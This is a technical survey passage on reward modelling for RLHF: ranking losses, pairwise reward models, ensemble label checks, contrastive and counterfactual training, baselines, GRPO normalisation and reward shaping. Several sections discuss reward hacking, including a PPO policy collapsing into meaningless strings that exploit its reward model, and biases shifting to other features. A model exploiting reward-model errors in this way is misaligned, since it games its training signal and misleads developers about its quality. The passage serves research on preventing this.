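Annotators can also rank several candidates at once. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

These comparisons overlap heavily. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what 36 unrelated yes-or-no labels could carry. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, since each response could appear in up to eight updates. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together, which also saves computation because the reward model scores each of the nine responses once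 instead of eight times.

The Plackett–Luce model, which *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) sets out, gives a probability to the whole ranking instead. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, each made from the candidates that remain:

P(A, then B, then C) = e^r(A)/(e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B)/(e^r(B) + e^r(C))

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probability of this order is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. With two candidates, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor, so rankings still do not determine the prompt offset.

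It isn't clear that the full ranking model, Plackett–Luce, works better than splitting rankings into pairs. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can make learning under Plackett–Luce more data-efficient, but in their experiments a method that split the rankings into pairs performed better and needed less computation. Xu and Kankanhalli found that both Plackett–Luce and the pairwise model become fragile when preferences are nearly certain, though Plackett–Luce is less fragile.

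In a Bradley–Terry model, if A and C each beat B 99% of the time, A's implied win rate against C is 50%. If A's win rate against B rises to 99.9%, its implied win rate against C rises to 91%. A few mislabelled pairs could therefore greatly change the scores of strong candidates.

### Reward models that read two candidates together

An ordinary reward model is trained on pairs of responses but scores one response at a time, as *PaTaRM* (2025) points out. A pairwise reward model takes the prompt and two candidates together as input and predicts which candidate is better. It can directly compare the places where the two answers differ, such as a step in a calculation. Its output is a preference rather than a score, so it has no prompt offset, and developers can average the outputs of several pairwise models without correcting for an offset.

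Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained both kinds of model on the same data. Their accuracy on RewardBench was:

| Base model | Scores one candidate | Reads two together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 65.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 79.1% | 81.2% |

Reading two candidates together helped the larger models but badly hurt the smallest one. Even at 9 billion parameters, it lowered the score on the reasoning questions from 91.2% to 85.9%. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a more favourable result for PairJudge, a model that writes out its reasoning before choosing between two solutions to a mathematics problem. PairJudge picks the best of many solutions through a knockout tournament, and it clearly beat the reward models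 it was compared with, especially on harder problems. Some of that gain may come from the written reasoning.

The main weakness of pairwise models is that their verdict can depend on which candidate comes first. The survey suggests using them when candidates are close in quality, but also reports that order effects cause the most trouble in those cases. *J1* (2025) trained language models to judge answers and tried several ways to reduce the problem. Its best pairwise judge still gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 20% of pairs when the order was reversed. A version that scored one response at a time can't have this problem, but it gave both responses the same score in at least 9% of pairs.

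Average accuracy can hide the effect of the order in which candidates are presented. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, notes that a pair whose verdict flips with the order always counts as 50% correct when accuracy is averaged over both orders. An average of 80% could therefore mean that a judge is consistently right on 80% of pairs and consistently wrong on the rest, or that it is consistently right on 60% and its verdict depends on the order for the other 40%. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty during training when a model's preference between two candidates changes if their order is reversed. A developer can also average the judgements from both orders, which takes twice the computation.

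Pairwise verdicts can also be intransitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Scores can't represent such a cycle, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. A cycle can accurately reflect disagreement among annotators. If one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then a two-to-one majority supports every step of the cycle. A Bradley–Terry model trained on these votes would give all three answers the same score. A pairwise model could reproduce the votes exactly, but no answer would beat both of the others, and the winner of a knockout tournament would be whichever answer skipped the first round.

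The number of calls to the reward model can also be a problem. *RewardAnything* (2025) gives the example of ten responses to one prompt, which form 45 pairs. For the larger samples that best-of-n often uses, the gap is much wider:

| Method | Calls for 10 candidates | Calls for 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate | 10 | 64 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 90 | 4,032 |
| Knockout tournament in both orders | 18 | 126 |

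An ensemble of five reward models multiplies all these numbers by five. The tournament takes less computation but is less reliable, because the best of 64 candidates has to win six rounds. If each verdict is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the best candidate wins the tournament 53% of the time.

### Letting an ensemble vote on the labels

So far the ensemble's job has been to score new responses. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, used one to check the training labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue, changing only the order of the data. For each training pair, every model gave a score gap:

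gap = r(chosen response) − r(rejected response)

Subtracting one candidate's reward from the other's cancels each model's prompt-dependent offset, so the ten models' reward gaps are directly comparable. The mean gap estimates how strong the preference is, and the standard deviation measures how much the models disagree about it.

About 25% of the pairs had a mean gap below zero, even though all ten models had been trained on those labels. In one such pair, the prompt asked how to study efficiently for a test. The annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of practical advice, and the mean gap was −5.86. A pair of near-identical questions about a running routine had a mean gap of 0.003. When a user asked for a singer's home address, refusing scored 9.16 points higher on average than supplying an address.

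Wang and colleagues then sorted the training pairs by mean gap, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group alone:

| Group, by mean gap | Accuracy of a model trained on that group |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than chance |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Clearly better than chance |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best |

They checked the votes by having GPT-4 label the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest mean gaps, 54.4% of the pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest.

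The standard deviation would have been a poor guide to bad labels, because it was lowest for pairs in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends. It was 0.22 for the running questions, which the models scored as equally good, and 0.99 for the pair with the refusal, which they scored as better. A developer who discarded the pairs with the highest standard deviations would lose many of the clearest preferences and keep the ambiguous ones.

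Wang and colleagues used the mean gap to change the training in three ways. The simplest was to flip the labels of the pairs with the lowest mean gaps. Flipping the labels of the 500 lowest validation pairs would raise their agreement with GPT-4 from 16.4% to 83.6%, but flipping labels would not improve agreement for pairs with a mean gap near zero.

Softening a label, also called label smoothing, treats it as correct with probability 1 − α:

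loss = −(1 − α)·log σ(gap) − α·log σ(−gap)

With softened labels, the loss is lowest when the gap between the two candidates' rewards is log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 for α = 0.1, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Softening also helped with the strongest preferences. When a model was trained on those pairs with ordinary labels, its training loss quickly fell close to zero while its validation loss rose, a sign that it was relying on superficial patterns.

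A margin makes the loss demand a larger gap where the preference is stronger:

loss = −log σ(gap − m), where m is the ensemble's mean gap for that pair

In the earlier example with a gap of 1.2, the slope of the ordinary loss was −0.23. A margin of 2 makes it −0.69, so training pushes the scores apart three times as hard. The margin presumably belongs inside the logarithm, although the paper prints it outside, where it would be a constant with no effect on training.

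When Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, training was much steadier with reward models trained on flipped or softened labels. The KL divergence rose steadily with these models, but shot up and fluctuated late in training with the ordinary reward model and with one that used margins alone. GPT-4 judged the policies from the steadier runs clearly better on harmful prompts but only slightly better on helpful ones.

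The ten models were trained on the same data and probably share many mistakes, which averaging their gaps does not remove. If all ten overvalue long answers, they will disagree with annotators who correctly chose a short one, and flipping those labels will strengthen the bias. GPT-4's agreement is only partly reassuring, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, also favour longer and vaguer answers than people do. Some of the rejected labels may reflect minority tastes rather than mistakes.

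Developers can get margins without an ensemble. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu (2025) asks annotators which of two preferences is stronger and infers a margin for each pair from their answers. With DPO, this method produced better policies than fixed margins or no margins, including when a language model gave the answers. It requires more work from annotators but avoids relying on the reward models' biases.

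### Contrastive losses on representations

In this literature, "contrastive" can describe either a comparison between a better and a worse response, as in the Bradley–Terry loss, or a loss that changes how the network represents responses internally, without using preference labels. Wang and colleagues tried adding a loss of the second kind to reward model training, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested it in more detail in *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning*. They wanted to reduce the heavy overlap they had seen between ordinary reward models' representations of chosen and rejected responses.

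One version uses SimCSE, a method for learning sentence representations. The network processes each response twice with different random dropout, which gives two slightly different vectors, h_i and h_i′. The loss for response i is

loss_i = −log [exp(sim(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h_j′)/τ)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar vectors, and the sum runs over every response in the batch, including i. Minimizing the loss makes the vectors for the two versions of a response more similar and the vectors for different responses less similar. For example, if τ is 0.1 and the two versions of a response have a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.13 when the only other response in the batch has a similarity of 0.7 to it, and almost zero when that similarity is 0.1.

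Training minimises the preference loss plus a constant times this loss. The added term pushes the representations of a chosen and a rejected response apart only because they are different texts. It pushes those of two equally good responses just as far apart, and it contains no information about which response is better. At best, it makes the representation more detailed, so that training on the preference loss can use more of the differences between responses.

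Chen and colleagues also applied the loss to difference vectors, h(chosen) − h(rejected), instead of single responses. This pushes the differences for separate pairs to point in different directions. But a linear scoring layer needs all the differences to share a component in the direction that raises the score. Both can happen in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the two losses partly conflict.

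The other version uses SwAV, which groups representations into clusters instead of comparing individual responses directly. Dropout produces two representations of each response, and SwAV trains the network to predict the cluster of one from the other, so both end up near the same cluster centres.

Chen and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and measured their accuracy on two familiar datasets and two unfamiliar ones, WebGPT and SHP:

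| Added loss | HH-RLHF | Summaries | WebGPT (unfamiliar) | SHP (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 73.2% | 60.2% | 52.1% |
| SimCSE | 74.6% | 73.5% | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| SimCSE on differences | 73.8% | 73.4% | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| SwAV | 74.1% | 73.8% | 62.8% | 53.1% |
| SwAV on differences | 73.6% | 73.1% | 62.1% | 53.5% |

The average gain was 0.9 to 2.1 points on the unfamiliar data and at most 0.6 on the familiar data. A larger gain on unfamiliar data is desirable, but the effects are small. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, changing only the random seed moved test accuracy by up to about a point. Accuracy on SHP stayed close to chance in every case.

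The trained policies improved more than expected from these accuracies. On harmful prompts, the policy trained with SimCSE won 66% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 7%, although SimCSE had the smallest average gain on unfamiliar data. The other versions mostly tied with ordinary PPO on those prompts. On MT-Bench, scores rose from 5.8 to between 6.0 and 6.5. On Arena-Hard, which also uses GPT-4 as the judge, the new policies won 54% to 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Their answers were also 7% to 17% longer, which may account for part of the gain.

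Wang and colleagues also proposed MetaRM, a method for handling the unfamiliar responses that a policy starts to produce during training. They had noticed that reward models give such responses nearly equal scores. Before each ordinary update, MetaRM temporarily adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for unlabelled responses from the current policy. It then computes the preference loss at the adjusted weights and applies the resulting update to the original weights. The reward model therefore learns more from labelled pairs that also help separate the new responses. But because the new responses have no labels, the method has no way to check whether it is separating them in the right order.

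### Pairs that isolate one feature

The candidates in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Researchers have therefore built pairs that differ in only one way, first to test reward models and later to train them.

*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides an early example, a test called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar prompts with different correct answers. In one item, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and the second asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue). For each prompt, the reward model should score the correct answer above the other prompt's answer. It should also score each answer higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt.

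| | Choosing the answer | Choosing the prompt | Ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 7-billion-parameter reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With two general remedies | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of this kind | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

Prompt offsets partly explain the poor result for choosing the prompt, because that test compares scores for two different prompts. They can't explain the poor result for choosing the answer, because both scores in that test belong to the same prompt. The reward model's scores apparently depended mostly on whether a text looked like a good answer, and only weakly on whether it answered the question.

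ConvexDA, one of the two general remedies, makes five variants of each training example by substituting synonyms and trains on one that differs markedly from the others. The other, RewardFusion, averages a response's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Fine-tuning on contrast pairs worked better, though Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because this method trains on the same format as the test. Training a policy with the fine-tuned reward model raised human ratings of the usefulness of its answers to Stack Exchange questions from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed.

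More recent work uses language models to write the pairs. *RRM* (2024) added training pairs designed to separate signals that depend on the prompt from features that look good on any prompt. Srivastava and colleagues extended this idea in a method called Crome. A language model lists what makes an answer to the given prompt good, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in just one of those respects. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on style, Crome also attaches two answers to an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie, since neither answers it. The loss for a tie is

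tie loss = −½·[log σ(gap) + log σ(−gap)]

The loss term for tied answers is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points. The paper's combined formula subtracts this term instead of adding it, which is presumably a misprint, since subtracting it would push the scores of tied answers apart. A developer using this method doesn't need to know in advance which stylistic features the reward model might exploit.

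The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, scoring one candidate at a time, reached 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with RRM and 85.5% with Crome. Crome's advantage over RRM came mainly from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%), but Crome did worse on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%).

Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on rewordings that leave the meaning unchanged. In the pairwise setting, Crome was more accurate than the other methods on 21 of 23 types of rewording. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the original test, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead comes from being more accurate on the original test.

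In best-of-n selection with 4 candidates, Crome's picks won 28% of comparisons against an ordinary reward model's picks and lost 14%. With 32 candidates, they won 45% and lost 22%. The lead grew from 14 to 23 percentage points only because there were fewer ties. Crome won 67% of the decided comparisons in both cases.

The labels on such pairs affect what the reward model learns. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add an unwanted feature, such as jargon, to the rejected response and kept the original chosen response as the preferred one. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the reward model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed its RewardBench score. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose for list formatting (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). Because the feature always appears in the rejected response,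 the reward model learns to penalize it everywhere, including where people like it or don't mind it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) builds similar pairs, but only for biases it has already found in a particular reward model, and a judge checks that the chosen response is still better and lacks the bias. This left between 528 and 811 pairs for each of three reward models.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewritten responses to decide how much to trust each existing pair, instead of adding new ones. Their method strips surface features such as formatting from the chosen response and measures how much the score gap changes. With s for the average change plus a penalty for each reversed preference, the pair gets a weight of

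weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing the formatting shrinks a gap from 1.2 to 0.9, then s is 0.3 and the pair keeps 70% of its influence. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter model. Random guessing would score 50%, so the smaller model no longer favored the worse answers but still did no better than chance.

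The weights have to be recomputed as the reward model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training, because the model had not yet developed the tendencies that the weights were meant to detect.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without rewritten pairs. They train a separate decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response, because a response that addresses the prompt should contain more information about it. The difference in reconstruction error between the two responses serves as a margin in the preference loss. With a 9-billion-parameter model, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for RRM. Length also had almost no effect on the reward model's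 preferences when it compared longer and shorter versions of the same answer. On safety questions, though, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, because a good refusal often contains little information about the request and so has a high reconstruction error, as an off-topic response would.

Because these methods change what every ensemble member learns, they can reduce the shared error that averaging leaves behind, but they can also replace it with a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with a length penalty. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither its confidence nor its accuracy.

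Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can distinguish removing a bias from moving it to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The difference appears only in the responses of a policy optimised against the corrected reward model. They review 30 published methods for reducing bias and find none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy together, regardless of which one the correction targeted.

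## Scoring a candidate against other candidates during policy training

Comparing candidates can also help during policy training, once the reward model is finished. A developer can reward each response for how far its score exceeds the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Like comparisons in the training data, this cancels errors that shift the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, but it does not remove a general bias towards a feature such as length.

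### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, compute such a reward in four steps:

1. Before PPO begins, they sample k baseline responses to every training prompt from the starting model, which is the language model before reinforcement learning.
2. The reward model scores the baseline responses, and they store the scores.
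3. During PPO, they subtract the mean of the prompt's baseline scores from each new response's score.
4. They multiply the result by λ, the running mean of the original rewards divided by the running mean of the contrastive rewards, to restore the original scale.

If five baseline answers to the question about the South African president score 0.3, 0.3, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their mean is 0.5. A new answer that scores 1.5 then has a contrastive reward of 1.0 before rescaling.

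Shen and colleagues trained policies and reward models based on Llama 7B on three datasets: HH-RLHF, OpenAI's Reddit summaries and a safety dataset from Peking University. GPT-4 compared the contrastive policy's responses with those of other policies, with each pair shown in both orders. Three annotators then voted on the pairs that GPT-4 rated as ties or judged differently when the order changed. The table gives the contrastive policy's wins and losses after those votes, and the remaining comparisons are ties.

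| Task | Against the starting model | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 63.7% to 9.8% | 40.2% to 28.4% | 32.4% to 14.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 66.7% to 21.6% | 73.5% to 14.7% | 48.0% to 29.5% |
| Summaries | 61.0% to 32.0% | 58.0% to 35.0% | 59.0% to 31.0% |
| Safety | 45.0% to 32.3% | 36.3% to 34.0% | 36.7% to 30.6% |

The paper's main table lists 58.0% to 35.0% for helpful dialogue against PPO. These figures are identical to those for summaries against DPO, probably because of a copying error, so the table above uses the result from a later experiment in the same paper.

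Judged by GPT-4 alone, the contrastive policy led the starting model by 19 to 58 percentage points and both DPO and PPO by 7 to 27. The dialogue and summary tests used only about 100 prompts each, so the leads over PPO in the table have standard errors of 7 to 9 points. Two other reward models, UltraRM and PairRM, gave different estimates of the gain, although both were trained on the same dataset. On the safety prompts, UltraRM preferred the contrastive policy to PPO 51.8% of the time, and PairRM did so 76.3% of the time.

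In a separate test with Mistral 7B, the contrastive policy scored 6.90 on MT-Bench and the PPO policy 6.88. The difference was larger on a set of adversarial prompts, where attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time against the contrastive policy and 11.6% against the PPO policy.

### What subtracting a baseline can change

The stored baseline score depends only on the prompt. Call it b(x). The average contrastive reward, before rescaling, is

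average of r(x, y) − average of b(x)

The policy doesn't choose the prompts, so it can't affect the second term, and the same policy maximises both rewards. With a KL penalty, the closed-form optimum is also the same, because b(x) cancels just as a prompt offset does.

The expected policy gradient doesn't change either. Policy-gradient methods multiply each response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, so subtracting b(x) changes the expected gradient for a prompt by −b(x) times

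Σ π(y | x)·∇log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

The sums are over all responses. The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one.

Subtracting a baseline changes how much the gradient estimate varies from sample to sample. Suppose the Ramaphosa and Zuma answers are equally likely and score 11.5 and 10.3, and a single parameter θ sets the log-odds between them. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for Ramaphosa and −0.5 for Zuma. Without a baseline, sampling one answer gives a gradient estimate of either 5.75 or −5.15, which average 0.30. With a baseline of 10.9, the estimate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for the first answer and −0.6 × −0.5 = 0.30 for the second, so the average is unchanged and the estimate no longer varies with the answer sampled.

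Any real gain from contrastive rewards must therefore come from lower gradient variance, from the rescaling, or from details of PPO such as an inaccurate value function. A perfect value function would already subtract the expected score for each prompt, making the baseline redundant.

The effect of k, the number of baseline responses, is consistent with the variance explanation. If scores have variance W among responses to one prompt, a mean of k baseline scores adds noise with variance W/k. With one baseline response, the lead over PPO was about 3 points on both helpful dialogue and summaries, and with five it was 18.5 and 28 points, respectively. On harmless dialogue, however, k made little difference.

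The rescaling is harder to defend. Multiplying the reward by λ has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the KL weight by λ. If the original rewards average 2 and the contrastive rewards average 0.5, λ is 4, and a KL weight of 0.05 acts like 0.0125. Adding 3 to every score would raise λ to 10 without changing any preference. At the start of training the policy is still the starting model, so the contrastive rewards average about zero and λ can be very large. It can also be negative, and training would then favour the worse responses. Shen and colleagues also dropped the common step of dividing rewards by their running standard deviation, because it slowed learning, and they don't say whether their ordinary PPO runs kept it. The comparison with PPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

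### The theorem about contrastive rewards

Shen and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that contrastive rewards penalise uncertainty. It assumes that true quality r* and the reward r are both either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the chance that the reward model gives a bad response a 1, and c₁ the chance that it gives a good response a 0. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

average of (r − r_base) = (1 − c₀ − c₁)·P(r ≠ r_base)·(2P(r* = 1) − 1)

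This fails when the policy is identical to the baseline. The left side is then zero, because both kinds of response come from the same distribution. Suppose that 80% of responses are good and both error rates are 10%. The reward model gives a reward of 1 to 74% of responses (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so two independent responses get different rewards 38% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). The right side is 0.8 × 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.18.

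The proof in the appendix relies on assumptions that are missing from the theorem. One is that the new response and the baseline response are equally likely to get matching rewards whether the new response is good or bad. This fails in the example, where the rewards match 69% of the time when the new response is good and 31% of the time when it is bad. If the responses are sampled independently and the reward model is at all informative, the assumption holds only when exactly half of the baseline responses get a reward of 1. The proof also swaps c₀ and c₁ in two places, which is harmless only if they are equal.

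The correct result is simpler. If a fraction p of the policy's responses are good, their average reward is c₀ + p(1 − c₀ − c₁). The same formula applies to the baseline with its own fraction, p_base. Subtracting gives

average of (r − r_base) = (1 − c₀ − c₁)·(p − p_base)

The average difference is zero when the policy and the baseline are equally good. Errors shrink this difference, but even without a baseline they shrink the difference between any two policies' average rewards by the same factor. The penalty on uncertainty therefore comes from noisy binary rewards, and subtracting a baseline does not add to it.

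Shen and colleagues also argue from the theorem's last factor that contrastive rewards give less weight to difficult prompts. In their experiments, however, the method helped most on prompts where the starting model scored poorly. That finding is hard to interpret, because a low score may reflect the prompt offset instead of a poor answer.

### Using the other candidates as the baseline

A baseline from the starting model becomes outdated as the policy improves, until almost every new response scores above it. The leave-one-out method, which *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to RLHF, avoids this by sampling several candidates from the current policy and using the mean score of the others as each candidate's baseline. This requires extra sampling at every training step.

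GRPO also compares candidates from the current policy, but it subtracts the mean of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are both methods with four candidates, whose scores have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.61:

| Score | Minus group mean | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
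| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

The group mean includes the candidate's own score, so it isn't a function of the prompt alone and the earlier proof doesn't apply directly. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that including it is harmless. With G candidates, subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out value, a factor of three quarters in this table. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

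Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training optimises, because each prompt has a different divisor. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias towards questions of certain difficulties and proposed dropping the division. Bay and Yearick calculated this bias for right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, in large groups the division weights that question by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A question with a 5% success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

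### How normalisation magnifies noise

Dividing every gap between the scores in the four-candidate example by 100 gives 1.010, 1.000, 0.995 and 0.995. The leave-one-out value of the best candidate falls from 1.33 to 0.013, but its GRPO value is still 1.63. GRPO therefore reinforces the best candidate as strongly when its lead is trivial as when it is large.

When an automatic checker marks answers right or wrong, equally good answers all get the same score, so the group's standard deviation is zero and it has no effect on training. A reward model almost never gives exact ties. If all the candidates are equally good, small errors in their scores decide which ones GRPO reinforces, and the update is as large as it would be if the candidates differed in quality. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) makes the same point about rewards estimated from a limited number of people, where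 the choice of respondents can determine which answers training favours.

Suppose the reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. On a prompt where the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, error accounts for 1% of the variance in scores. If true quality has a standard deviation of 0.05, error accounts for 80% of the variance (0.01/(0.0025 + 0.01)). GRPO still gives both prompts the same total influence. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result, that the minimum noise in a prompt's normalised gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards.

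Averaging an ensemble of five members with independent errors would reduce the share of error on the second prompt from 80% to 44%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the share would fall only to 73%.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect of the division by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 48.7% to 52.6%. On creative writing prompts from Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty intervals overlap slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where the rewards were exact.

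### When scores are too close together

Without the division, close scores slow training instead. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a reward model's scores have low variance over the responses that a policy is likely to give to a prompt, the gradient is small and stays small for a long time. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps.

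An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks responses. Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with the leave-one-out method and treated the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They put all the rewards on a common scale and made a compressed version of the true reward that ranked every pair correctly but left smaller gaps between the scores.

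| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own outputs | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 0.256 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 0.111 |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, even the true reward raised quality more slowly than one of the learned reward models did. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

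Across five learned reward models and the compressed reward, the correlation with the gain in true quality after one epoch was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the compressed reward, which was built to be accurate but slow to train the policy. Best-of-n avoids this slowness because it uses only the ranking of the candidates.

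Razin and colleagues suggest that an ensemble makes uniformly close scores less likely, since one member may separate candidates that another scores alike. But averaging members' scores also reduces their variance across candidates. If five members' scores each have variance 1 and each pair has a correlation of 0.6, their mean has variance 0.68. If one of two members gives every candidate the same score and the other has variance 1, the mean has variance 0.25. An ensemble thus protects against picking an uninformative reward model but usually separates candidates less than a typical member does.

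### A reward that levels off

Subtracting a baseline leaves the optimum unchanged because subtraction shifts all of a prompt's rewards equally. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, add a nonlinear step that does change the optimum. Their Preference As Reward (PAR) is

reward = average over reference responses of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

The references come from the starting model, as in the contrastive reward. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response would be preferred to the reference, so the reward lies between 0 and 1.

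Under PAR, a response that scores 2 points above a single reference gets a reward of 0.881, one that scores 6 above gets 0.998 and one that scores 10 above gets 0.99995. At the KL weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used in their main comparison, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the third response over the second by only 1.6, whereas with the original scores it would multiply them by e^800. It still multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 14 billion. PAR therefore removes most of the incentive to pursue extreme scores, but the policy can still exploit ordinary errors in the reward model. PAR also preserves a single reward model's ranking of the candidates for each prompt, so it would not change which response best-of-n selects.

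The baseline matters much more here than in the contrastive reward. For scores of 1.5 and 0.3, the sigmoid gives rewards 0.24 apart. A prompt offset of 5 would raise the scores to 6.5 and 5.3, whose rewards are only 0.003 apart. Subtracting a reference score before applying the sigmoid removes the offset. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the sigmoid without a reference performed much worse, and one reference per prompt worked about as well as ten.

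They trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one epoch and compared the final policies with the starting model, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Method | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Averaged weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
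| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Ordinary PPO had collapsed by the end. For example, when asked for slides about chips in aerospace, the model produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and cosmic terms. A stronger KL penalty also reduced the problem, so PAR's large lead is partly due to the weak penalty. In a second epoch, PAR's win rate held steady while the win rates of averaged weights and min–max rescaling fell.

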